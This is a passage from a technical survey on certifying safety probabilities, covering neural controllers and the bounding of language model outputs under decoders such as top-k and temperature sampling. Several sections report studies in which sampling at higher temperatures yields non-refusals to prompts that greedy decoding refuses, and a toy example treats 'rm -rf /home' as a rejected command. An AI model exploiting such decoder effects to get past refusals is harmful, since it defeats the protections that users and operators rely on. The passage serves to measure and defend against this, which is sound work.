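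This margin can require many grid points. In the two-neuron example, capping $V$ at 100 breaks no condition and gives $L_V = 20$, $L_f = 1$, $L_\pi = 0.5$ and $K = 50$. At the edge of the target, $V$ falls by only 0.0008, so $\tau$ must be below 0.000016. An even grid needs more than 600,000 points for a single state variable. A grid that is fine near the target and coarser where $V$ falls faster would need only about 1,100.

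Žikelić and colleagues tested three tasks with two state variables each, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and a three-hour time limit. They certified reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering between two obstacles. They compared these results with an earlier method that proves only that the system reaches the target, deriving a safety bound from its certificates afterwards. This gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and no result on the third, so it helps to train for reaching the target and staying safe at the same time.

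A second experiment separated checking a policy from improving it. Žikelić and colleagues trained the policies for 20 rounds instead of 100, then held them fixed and searched only for $V$. The search failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, it obtained guarantees of 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but it still failed on the pendulum. These guarantees apply to the changed policies, not the original ones. Certifying a finished controller without altering it would probably give results closer to those of the first search.

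### Logarithmic certificates

A threshold of 99.9999% requires $V$ to climb from at most 1 on the initial states to at least a million on the unsafe ones. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 999,999 divided by the distance between the two sets, which calls for an extremely fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network $U$ that represents the logarithm of $V$. It only has to climb from 0 to $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, about 13.8. The fourth condition becomes

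$$\ln \mathbb{E}_w\big[e^{U(f(x,\pi(x),w))}\big] \le U(x) - \varepsilon.$$

If $U$ meets these conditions, $e^U$ is an ordinary certificate and the proof above applies to it, at least on the bounded state spaces that Badings and colleagues assume.

The grid check also improves. An error of $\tau K$ in $U$ multiplies $e^U$ by a fixed factor, so the margin scales with the size of $V$ at each point. The ordinary check must use the steepest slope of $V$ anywhere, even at points where $V$ is small and nearly flat. In a numerical example with a threshold of 99.99%, Badings and colleagues show that the new check allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. With two state variables, the grid needs at least 3,600 times fewer points.

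For the two-neuron controller, take $U(x) = 4x^2 - 4$. A standard formula for Gaussian variables gives

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{U(x')}\big] \approx 1.087x^2 - 3.958,$$

so the fall is about $2.913x^2 - 0.0417$, which is positive everywhere outside the target. $U$ is at most 0 on the initial states and at least 396 on the unsafe ones. The failure probability is therefore at most $e^{-396}$, or about $10^{-172}$, where $x^2$ could only prove 1%. The corresponding $V$ would have to reach a 172-digit number, while its logarithm stays in a range that a network can easily represent.

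Badings and colleagues also compute smaller bounds on Lipschitz constants. The usual bound for a network multiplies the largest column sums of its weight matrices, which assumes that the worst cases in all layers occur at once. Their method weights each neuron by how much it can affect the output and uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is partly a linear function. On a toy network with two hidden neurons, their method reduces the bound from 10 to 4, the exact constant.

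The next table gives average times in seconds over ten random seeds. A dash means at least three seeds did not finish within 30 minutes. The older method is a reimplementation, in the same software, of the checks by Žikelić and colleagues.

| Problem | State variables | Older method, 90% | New method, 90% | New method, 99.99% | New method, 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 89 | 50 | 51 | 42 |
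| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | – | 109 | 138 | 175 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | – | 71 | 107 | 137 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | – | 68 | 122 | 137 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | – | 453 | 509 | 454 |
| Planar robot | 3 | – | 319 | 400 | – |

The time barely grows with the threshold, as expected, because the required height rises only from 2.3 at 90% to 13.8 at 99.9999%. Using logarithms helped more than the better Lipschitz constants. Logarithms alone reached 99.9999% on three of the four problems with two state variables, while the Lipschitz constants alone never exceeded 99.99%. The planar robot needed both improvements.

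These results also come from a learner that may change the policy. Badings and colleagues started it from policies trained with four other algorithms, and it usually found a certificate for 99.9999%, but some combinations failed and the best settings differed between tasks. The method assumes bounded noise, and the tasks it shares with Žikelić and colleagues use a triangular distribution, which rules out very large disturbances. When the proven failure rate is one in a million, a small error in the assumed distribution could easily add more risk than the proof allows for.

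### Training for the tightest bound

The choice of $V$ largely determines how tight the bound is. For the two-neuron controller, $|x|$ proves safety with probability at least 90%, $x^2$ proves at least 99%, and $e^{4x^2-4}$ bounds the failure probability at about $10^{-172}$. A method that searches only among simple functions can therefore give a poor bound for a very safe system.

*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* learns a function $V$ that bounds the probability of ever reaching a bad set, with no target to reach. $V$ must be non-negative, be at least 1 on the bad set, and not rise on average elsewhere. By Ville's inequality, $V(x)$ is then an upper bound on the probability of failure from $x$. The training objective is to make this bound as small as possible at the starting states. $V$ need not fall by a fixed $\varepsilon$, because the earlier proof used that condition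 only to show that the run stops.

The verifier is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. It searches for a state that violates the conditions, and $V$ is valid if the solver proves that no such state exists. This requires no grid or Lipschitz constant, so the plant's dynamics can be discontinuous, as in a program with if-statements. However, the verifier needs a formula for the expected next value of $V$, and Badings and colleagues point out that SMT solvers do not scale to large networks.

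The learner was compared with a symbolic method that considers only linear certificates. When the learner used the formulas of the program under analysis, its bounds on existing benchmarks were smaller than or comparable to the symbolic ones. A version that learned only from sampled states matched the symbolic method on more than half of the benchmarks. Both versions also handled some systems that the symbolic method could not.

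### Continuous time

All the proofs so far are about systems that move in steps. If a model updates an aircraft's position once a second, a proof about the model does not exclude a collision between two updates. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, work directly with stochastic differential equations, which have the form

$$dX_t = f(X_t)\,dt + g(X_t)\,dW_t$$

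once the policy is fixed. Here $f$ is the average motion, $g$ is the strength of the noise, and $W_t$ is a continuous random motion with independent Gaussian increments.

There is no next step whose expected value one could compute, so the certificate uses the expected rate of change of $V$. With a single state variable and a $V$ that does not depend on time, this rate is

$$GV(x) = f(x)\,V'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(x)^2\,V''(x).$$

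Certificates for deterministic systems omit the second term. Suppose $f(x) = -0.5x$ and $V(x) = x^2$. Without noise, $V$ falls at rate $x^2$. With noise of strength $0.5x$, it falls on average at only $0.75x^2$, and with noise of strength $1.2x$, it rises on average at $0.44x^2$. A certificate that ignored the noise would be wrong in the last case. $V$ must also be smooth because the formula contains a second derivative, which rules out ReLU networks.

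Neustroev and colleagues use conditions similar to the four above, but they also bound the probability that the system stays in the target. If $V$ is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 100 on the unsafe ones, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - 1/100$, or 99%. Inside the target, there is a second pair of levels, and $V$ must keep falling until it reaches the lower one. If these levels are 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of staying is at least $1 - 0.01/0.1$, or 90%. This guarantee is possible because the noise in their model vanishes at the equilibrium. In the two-neuron example, the noise has the same strength everywhere, so the system always leaves the target again.

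They check $V$ with interval bounds and demonstrate the method on systems that include an inverted pendulum with a neural controller.

### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a suitable reward this function yields a certificate, which could make a separate search unnecessary.

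Suppose the policy receives a reward of 1 at every step in the target, never leaves it after arrival, and is exactly $k$ steps away. Its value is $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting this from the largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives

$$W = \frac{1 - \gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $W$ is 2.71 three steps from the target, 1.9 at two steps, 1 at one step and 0 on arrival, so it falls at every step, as a certificate should.

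The theorem extends this to random systems and to requirements about endless runs, such as "return to the charger again and again". One of the two reward schemes requires knowing which regions the policy never leaves, while the other requires only the specification. Both apply to continuous state spaces but assume that the policy meets its requirement with probability 1, so they cannot certify a threshold such as 99%. The two-neuron controller has a tiny but positive probability of failure, so the theorem does not cover its safety requirement.

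Abate and colleagues ran their experiments on small grid worlds with finitely many states, where they could compute the value functions by solving equations. A learned value function contains errors, which matter most far from the target. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps to go, $W$ falls by only 0.00003 per step, so even a small error could make it rise instead. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the fall larger but usually makes value functions harder to learn. Any learned candidate would still need a verifier.

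### State dimensions and failed searches

Grid-based methods have handled at most four state variables. Badings and colleagues certified a probability of 99.99% on a four-variable problem within 90 minutes, but only for five of ten random seeds. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of cells in a finite model.

A search can end with "unknown" because the policy falls short of the threshold, the network for $V$ is too small, training got stuck, or the grid was too coarse. Badings and colleagues distinguish some of these cases by checking whether a grid point violates a condition even without the margin. If it does, the candidate is wrong and goes back to the learner. If the point violates the condition only because of the margin, the verifier refines the grid there.

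A candidate certificate can fail even when the policy is safe. For the two-neuron controller, $V(x) = x^4$ violates the fourth condition near the target. At $x = 0.12$, its value is 0.0002 and its expected next value is 0.0005. The other certificates nevertheless prove that the controller is extremely safe.

A policy that beats the threshold by some margin nearly always has a certificate. One can construct it by adding a tiny multiple of the expected number of remaining steps to the exact probability of failure from each state, then dividing the sum by $1-p$. The result meets all the conditions except possibly continuity, which may require some smoothing. But computing this certificate would require solving the original problem.

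An engineer needs direct evidence of failures to show that a policy misses its threshold. If 50 of 1,000 simulated runs from one initial state fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval puts the failure probability from that state above 3.7% with at least 95% confidence. This is enough to reject a claim that the policy succeeds with probability at least 99%.

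## How top-k and other decoders change what can happen

A language model's randomness comes from its decoder, which the operator chooses, and that choice determines which texts the model can produce. The noise in a control system, by contrast, comes from the physical world, and the engineer has to accept it.

### Text prefixes as states

The Markov chain of a language model has one state for each prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A state has to contain the whole text because any earlier token can affect the next probabilities. At each step, the decoder gives each token $i$ a probability $q_i$, and the chain moves with that probability to the prefix with $i$ added. Generation stops when the model writes an end token or reaches a length limit $L$.

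Every move makes the text longer, so the chain never returns to an earlier state. A single backward pass from the finished texts to the prompt therefore gives exact probabilities, as Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. Suppose a reply starts with "The" with probability 0.6 and with "A" otherwise, and the next token is forbidden with probability 0.1 after "The" and 0.02 after "A". The reply then contains a forbidden token with probability $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.068$.

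### Four decoders

Let $z_i$ be the model's score for token $i$ and $p_i$ its softmax probability. Greedy decoding sets $q_i = 1$ for the most probable token and 0 for all others. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a number $T > 0$ before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the token probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

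Top-k and top-p keep a set $S$ of tokens, drop the rest, and rescale what remains so that it adds up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad q_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In top-k, $S$ contains the $k$ most probable tokens. In top-p, it is the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

Top-k and top-p sampling were meant to improve the writing rather than make it safe. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) introduced top-k with $k = 10$ for writing stories, to keep out very unlikely words, which can spoil the rest of a text because the model never saw such mistakes in training. OpenAI's GPT-2 later used $k = 40$, according to *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020). *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p, or nucleus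 sampling, because no single $k$ suits every step. Depending on the prefix, there may be hundreds of reasonable next words or only one or two.

Top-k and top-p are still in common use. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists the GPT series, Gemini and Claude among the models that offer top-k or top-p, by default or as an option. For reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, providers usually suggest temperatures from 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

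### One distribution under six settings

Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the next token is A, B, C or D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and that D is forbidden.

| Decoder | A | B | C | D | D at least once in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 64% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 13% |
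| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | 92% |
| Top-3 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is $1 - (1 - q_D)^{20}$. A low temperature makes D rare but leaves it possible, while top-3 removes it completely.

If B is the forbidden token instead, top-2 raises its probability per step from 0.3 to 0.375, and its probability of appearing within three steps from 66% to 76%. If A is forbidden, greedy decoding chooses it at every step. Truncation can therefore remove a bad outcome or make it more likely. A guarantee applies to the model and decoder together, so an operator who changes a decoder setting needs a new guarantee.

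The settings also interact. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 gives the same result as top-3 here, because A and B total only 0.8 and C brings the sum to 0.95. But if the operator first applies a temperature of 2, the first three tokens total only 0.88, so top-p also keeps D, which has probability 0.12. Top-3 still excludes D, since temperature never changes the order of the tokens. A certificate for top-p therefore has to specify the temperature and whether the program applies it before or after the cut.

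### How much rescaling can add

Without a temperature change, truncation either makes a given text impossible or leaves it at least as likely as before. If the text remains possible, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 multiplies each token's probability by at most $1/0.9$, so a 20-token text becomes at most 8.2 times as likely. Top-k has a much looser limit, and Holtzman and colleagues note that its scaling factor can vary greatly from step to step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $k = 40$, the factor could in theory reach 1,250 in a single step, if all tokens were equally likely.

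Truncation can also remove necessary tokens. If D is the end token, unrestricted sampling ends the text after 20 tokens on average, but top-3 sampling never ends it. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that decoders of this kind can produce endless text from a model that would otherwise always stop. Truncation could also remove the first word of a refusal or a warning.

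*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves a condition under which truncation leaves only tokens that people might write in that place. If the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability in human text by more than $\delta$, it never overestimates a probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$, so it is enough to drop every token at or below that level. The condition is demanding, because a model that can be too low by a factor of two needs a cutoff of 0.5, which leaves at most one token. Even a perfect cutoff of this kind would not make a text safe, since people also write harmful things.

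### Small changes in the scores

Top-k is discontinuous. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2501 and 0.2499. Top-2 gives the second token a probability of 0.333 and the third a probability of 0. If a slightly different prompt moves 0.0002 from the second token to the third, the two swap places. When two tokens tie exactly, the definition lets the program pick either one. Rounding differences between two computers could cause a swap. Top-p has similar jumps where the running total crosses its threshold.

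Top-k makes it possible again to prove that D is never chosen. If at least $k$ other tokens outscore D for every prompt in a set, top-k cannot choose D at that step. This is a worst-case specification about the order of the scores, so an ordinary verifier can in principle check it. The drawback is that when the verifier's score ranges overlap, it may be unable to determine whether D is among the top $k$. A sound upper bound must then assume that D is kept, so the bound jumps from 0 to the probability D would have after rescaling.

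### Too many texts to list

A proof about one step covers one prefix or one set of prefixes, but a proof about a whole text has to cover every prefix the decoder can reach. Top-k sampling can produce up to $k^L$ different texts of $L$ tokens. For $k = 40$ and $L = 20$ this is about $10^{32}$ texts, which would take more than $10^{15}$ years to list at a billion per second. The example with A, B, C and D avoided this problem only because its probabilities were the same after every prefix.

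Real models usually put most of the next-token probability on a few tokens. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, ran several models on 153 prompts and found that the three most likely tokens together had an average probability above 90% for Google's Gemma models. But a program that follows tokens holding 90% of the probability at each of 20 steps covers only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the total probability of 20-token texts.

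In their check, they followed the most likely tokens at each step until the probabilities totalled 80%, with a maximum of 15 tokens, and stopped after five steps. The chain had about 17,000 states for Gemma-2B and 255,000 for Mistral-7B, and the Mistral case took more than 13 hours. Any method for longer texts therefore has to bound the total probability of bad text without visiting every prefix. They did not rescale the probabilities of the tokens they kept, and assigned the dropped probability to a separate end state. In the example above, B would keep its 0.3 instead of rising to 0.375. The reported probabilities of bad text are therefore lower bounds for unrestricted sampling and understate the risk under a decoder that rescales.

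### Other ways to write the same thing

Even if a decoder provably gives one phrase probability zero, the model may still produce the same content in other words or build the same word from smaller tokens. A useful requirement therefore describes a set of outputs through an oracle, which is a program or judge that decides whether a finished text is acceptable.

An example comes from research on unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget particular information. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested three models, each produced by a different unlearning method, by asking for the new number of a Polish bus route (669). With greedy decoding, all three returned irrelevant text. In 64 samples at a temperature of only 0.2, all three gave the number at least once, each in a different sentence, so banning any one of these sentences would not have blocked the other two.

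Their explanation is that the first token of the secret is the main barrier. Greedy decoding never picks it, but once sampling does, the model continues with high confidence. However, a model retrained without the relevant data also produced 669 in its samples. The old route number was 666, so a few of these "leaks" may be lucky guesses.

### Measured effects on refusals

Developers often test safety with greedy decoding because the results are easy to repeat. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that such a test records zero risk for any prompt whose greedy answer is safe. If sampled answers to that prompt are unsafe 5% of the time, 20 draws have a 64% chance of including at least one unsafe answer, the same risk as for token D.

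In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten answers at temperature 2, with truncation to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the answers were still refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. If every answer had the same 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, 57% of prompts would have received at least one such answer in ten tries. The measured share is lower partly because the failures cluster on certain prompts, and partly because it excludes incoherent answers, which the 8.1% includes. Some of the prompts were harmless, so not every lost refusal did damage.

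Howard and colleagues then changed the decoder to start a greedy answer, return it if it is a refusal, and otherwise discard it and sample as usual. This kept 98.3% of the refusals.

Raising the temperature can make harmful output less likely. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five samples at each temperature. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 1, the label changed between samples for 13% to 24% of the requests, compared with 5% to 12% under greedy decoding, where rounding differences and an inconsistent judge cause the changes. But the rate of full help was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the answers may simply have become less coherent. Even if answers stay coherent, a bad option of middling probability can become less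 likely as the temperature rises. Token B's probability rises from 0.247 at temperature 0.5 to 0.3 at 1, then falls to 0.294 at 2.

Larsen used plain requests, but *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two models on prompts that included deliberate attempts to get around safety training. Raising the temperature, the top-p threshold or $k$ increased the rate of harmful output, and temperature had the largest effect.

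### Measured effects on errors

Low temperatures also cause failures. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics problems and counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

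One of their explanations closely fits the definition of greedy decoding. Suppose a model should make progress with probability 0.7 and repeat itself with probability 0.3, but cannot tell the right next step from four wrong ones. Training then gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.14. Repetition, at 0.3, is the most likely choice, so greedy decoding repeats every time, while sampling repeats only 30% of the time. Sampling still takes the right step only 14% of the time, because the model can't identify it. Sampling can also cause errors. *Control the Temperature* (2025) found that in arithmetic, choosing any number other than the most likely one at certain steps tends to give a wrong answer.

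Spieker and colleagues looked for a safe range of sampling temperatures for a small model that plans how to manufacture a part, with shaping operations required to come before finishing ones. For two well-trained versions of the model, at temperatures up to 1, they proved that the probability of a correctly ordered plan was 0.9 or more for at least 97% of the test parts. At 1.3 this share dropped sharply. The method ignores very unlikely tokens and counts none of their probability as correct. A higher temperature shifts more probability to those tokens, so the share can drop even if the model makes no more ordering mistakes.

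## Bounding the probability of an output for one prompt

Anyone who runs a language model on their own hardware can see the exact probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so a verifier can add up the exact probabilities of texts instead of counting samples. Four recent methods do this for a single prompt, all by searching a tree of prefixes.

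### Two running totals

The root of the tree is the prompt with no output yet, which has probability 1. One forward pass, a run of the network on a prefix, gives the probability of every possible next token and therefore of every one-token extension of that prefix. When an extension ends the text, the oracle accepts or rejects it. As in branch and bound, the verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound, here on the probability of an acceptable text. It adds the probability of each accepted text to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of each rejected text from the upper bound.

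*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model that is asked to list files and answers with a command. The oracle rejects any command that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of the password file. The program, also called BEAVER, always expands the most probable prefix and, in this example, ignores anything with a probability of 0.08 or less.

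| Pass | Prefix expanded | Extensions and their probabilities | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | `ls` 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` 0.05, `cat` 0.05, end 0.03 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | `-la` 0.36, end 0.18, `-R` 0.06 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | end 0.30, `.` 0.06 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 4 | `echo` | `~` 0.10, end 0.05 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 5 | `rm` | `-rf` 0.10, end 0.02 | 0.48 to 1 |
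| 6 | `echo ~` | end 0.10 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `rm -rf` | `/home` 0.09, end 0.01 | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` | end 0.09 | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The remaining gap of 0.33 includes four finished texts that the program left unjudged because each was below the cutoff. Judging them would take no more forward passes and would narrow the bounds to 0.66 and 0.88.

The program can also reject a branch early, as soon as `rm` or `chmod` appears, because every continuation will contain that token. This saves three of the eight passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. Early rejection is only valid if no continuation of the rejected prefix can meet the requirement. If the requirement is "the text is a date like 2024-10-15", the program can't reject the prefix "2024", because it can still be completed to a valid date.

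Spieker and colleagues prove that such bounds are sound. Their program abandons a prefix if it is too improbable, breaks a known format rule or reaches the length limit. Let $P_D(\varphi)$ be the total probability of the finished texts in the tree $D$ that have a property $\varphi$, and $P_M(\varphi)$ the true probability under the model $M$. Then

$$P_D(\varphi) \;\le\; P_M(\varphi) \;\le\; P_D(\varphi) + P_D(\text{improbable}) + P_D(\text{malformed}) + P_D(\text{too long}).$$

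The bounds hold because every text the model can write either appears in the tree as a finished text or starts with exactly one abandoned prefix. The tree keeps the model's own probabilities, so finished texts with the property contribute their exact probability to both bounds, and the lower bound counts only these. The texts that start with an abandoned prefix have, in total, the probability of that prefix. How many of them have the property is unknown, so the upper bound assumes that all of them do. If no text that starts with a malformed prefix can have the property, the "malformed" term drops out.

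### Which prefix to expand next

The bounds are valid whatever the order of expansion, so the order affects only the amount of computation. Suresh and colleagues prove that, among methods that expand one prefix per forward pass, expanding the most probable prefix first takes the fewest passes to leave no unfinished prefix with a probability above a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A text never becomes more probable as it grows, so a prefix above $\varepsilon$ can be reached only through shorter prefixes that are also above $\varepsilon$. Any such method has to expand every unfinished prefix above $\varepsilon$, and BEAVER expands no others. Prefixes of equal length have a total probability of at most 1, so fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them can exceed $\varepsilon$. For texts of up to 32 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this limits the search to 32,000 passes, however large the vocabulary.

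The theorem is about the largest unfinished prefix, but users usually care about the gap or the verdict. If a prefix of probability 0.5 needs 30 more tokens to finish and one of probability 0.4 needs only one, a verifier with ten passes left should choose the second. A code-completion test with Qwen3-4B showed a similar trade-off. A rule that favours branches where violations have already been found settled 178 of 300 prompts, compared with 157 for BEAVER's rule, but used 30% more passes.

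In the same test, the gap closes slowly. The model completes C or C++ code with at most 32 tokens, and the oracle is a detector of insecure code. With a tolerance of 0.01, the average gap was 0.393 after 219 passes. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it was 0.153 after 6,126 passes, so 28 times as many passes narrowed the gap by a factor of only 2.6. The remaining probability is spread over many texts that are each very unlikely.

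Spieker and colleagues first build a tree with fixed cutoffs, then add back some of the tokens that the cutoffs dropped. In each round, their program ranks the dropped tokens by the probability of reaching them, expands the top five and recomputes the bounds. Five rounds reduced the median unexplored probability from 0.048 to 0.035 for a model with a moderate amount of training data, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for one with very little.

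### Kept tokens and the deployed decoder

LLMCHECKER, by Gross and colleagues, keeps the most likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability $\alpha$ or a maximum number $k$, and does not rescale their probabilities. It therefore checks a bounded part of the model's own generation process rather than a top-k decoder that someone might deploy.

In the toy model, a top-2 decoder rescales 0.60 and 0.15 to add up to 1, so the first token is `ls` with probability 0.8 or `echo` with probability 0.2. The decoder can produce four of the finished texts in the table, and their rescaled probabilities add up to 0.91, so the probability of an acceptable command is at least that high. A program that keeps the same tokens without rescaling gets 0.63, which is a valid lower bound for unrestricted sampling but needlessly low for the top-2 decoder.

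A verifier for a top-k decoder only needs to multiply the rescaled probabilities. The proof of the interval theorem still holds because it requires only that the next-token probabilities add up to 1. Suresh and colleagues report results only for unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. BEAVER drops unlikely tokens to save memory but adds their probability to the upper bound, so the interval remains valid for the full distribution.

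LLMCHECKER also attaches a number to each prefix, such as a score for whether its words lean male or female, and passes the chain to a model checker with a PCTL query like

$$P_{=?}\,[\,F\ \text{gender} > 0\,],$$

which asks for the probability that the text ever leans male. After "The player won because", the result within five tokens was 0.0365 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.0030 for leaning female. For Gemma-2B the figures were 0.0020 and 0.0001. Gross and colleagues conclude that these models favour male terms, but both figures are lower bounds. A search that keeps 80% of the probability at each step can leave two thirds of it unexplored after five steps, which is far more than either number.

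Another run shows that the five-token run with $\alpha = 0.8$ missed a large part of the probability. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and practically no limit on $k$, Gemma-2B reached a male-leaning text within two tokens with probability 0.005. The true probability within five tokens must be at least that high, but the five-token run found only 0.002.

Lower bounds are more useful when they are large. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B has a probability of at least 0.33 of producing five tokens that score above 90 for similarity to the original. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 0.06. If copying the novel counts as a failure and the highest acceptable probability is, say, 10%, the bound of 0.33 is enough to prove that Gemma-7B exceeds the limit.

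### A planner with perfect test accuracy

Spieker and colleagues checked a small manufacturing planner that has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and handles 7,840 possible parts. They tested eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of these parts. With greedy decoding, the versions trained on at least 15% gave the right plan for every test part. For each test part, they built a tree that left out tokens with probability below 0.5% and whole prefixes with probability below 0.01%.

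| Share of parts used for training | Test accuracy (greedy) | Certified probability of a finished, well-formed plan (average) | Test parts with a certified probability of at least 0.9 for a correctly ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 58% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

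Versions with the same perfect accuracy thus have different certified probabilities. The missing 9.3% at 15% training is unexplored probability and may consist entirely of good plans. By the theorem, the true average for the 70% version lies between 0.974 and 1. When Spieker and colleagues lowered the token cutoff to 0.01% on a sample of parts, the lower bound for this version rose to 0.981. They call the remaining 1.9% irreducible and attribute it to valid alternative plans. That may be right, but their program did not follow those plans to the end, so the 1.9% can't be counted as either success or failure.

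From 10% training upwards, no tree contained a plan with its operations in the wrong order. This does not show that such plans are rare, because it only gives a lower bound of zero on their probability, which holds for any model. At 10% training, the trees left 15.5% of the probability unexplored on average, and misordered plans could account for all of it. Proving that misordered plans are rare requires the lower bound on correctly ordered plans, as in the last column of the table. If correctly ordered plans have probability at least 0.9, misordered plans have probability at most 0.1.

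When a tree contains a violation, the program can find the most probable one with a standard shortest-path algorithm, because the most probable path has the smallest sum of negative log probabilities. For the version with 1% training data, it found a plan that starts with grinding, a finishing operation, before the part has been shaped. The model generates this plan with probability 0.0035, but greedy decoding never produces it.

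Changing the temperature changes the tree's probabilities, so the program must build a new tree for each temperature. The drop above temperature 1 described earlier was for two well-trained versions. For the version trained on 1% of the data, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raised the share of parts that passed the 0.9 test from 0% to 79%.

A factory could also sample several plans and keep one that passes an automatic check of the order. Within ten draws, the weakest version would produce a correctly ordered plan almost every time at temperature 0.5, but 52% of the time at temperature 1. A correctly ordered plan can still be wrong in other ways. Ten draws at temperature 0.5 included the reference plan only 56% of the time, compared with 47% for a single greedy answer.

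### A molecule generator with an outside oracle

The second system is an 87-million-parameter model that writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. The oracle is RDKit, a chemistry program that rejects impossible molecules, such as those where an atom has too many bonds. The vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens, and the trees for 200 short prompts had 13,150 states on average. Building a tree took 485 seconds per prompt, and checking it took another 43 seconds.

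For 90 prompts, the tree contained at least one valid molecule. Averaged over these prompts, the total probability was 0.248 for finished texts and 0.084 for valid ones, so about two thirds of the finished probability belonged to impossible molecules, which a check for completeness alone would have missed. But three quarters of the probability remained unexplored, so by the theorem, the average probability of a valid molecule is between 0.084 and 0.836. The model may do much better, or somewhat worse, on longer molecules than on those that finish within 20 tokens.

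For the other 110 prompts, no valid molecule appeared in the explored part of the tree. Spieker and colleagues write that the model never produces one for these prompts, which is a stronger claim than their result supports. For 16 of them, the explored part contained no finished text.

### Lower bounds on harm

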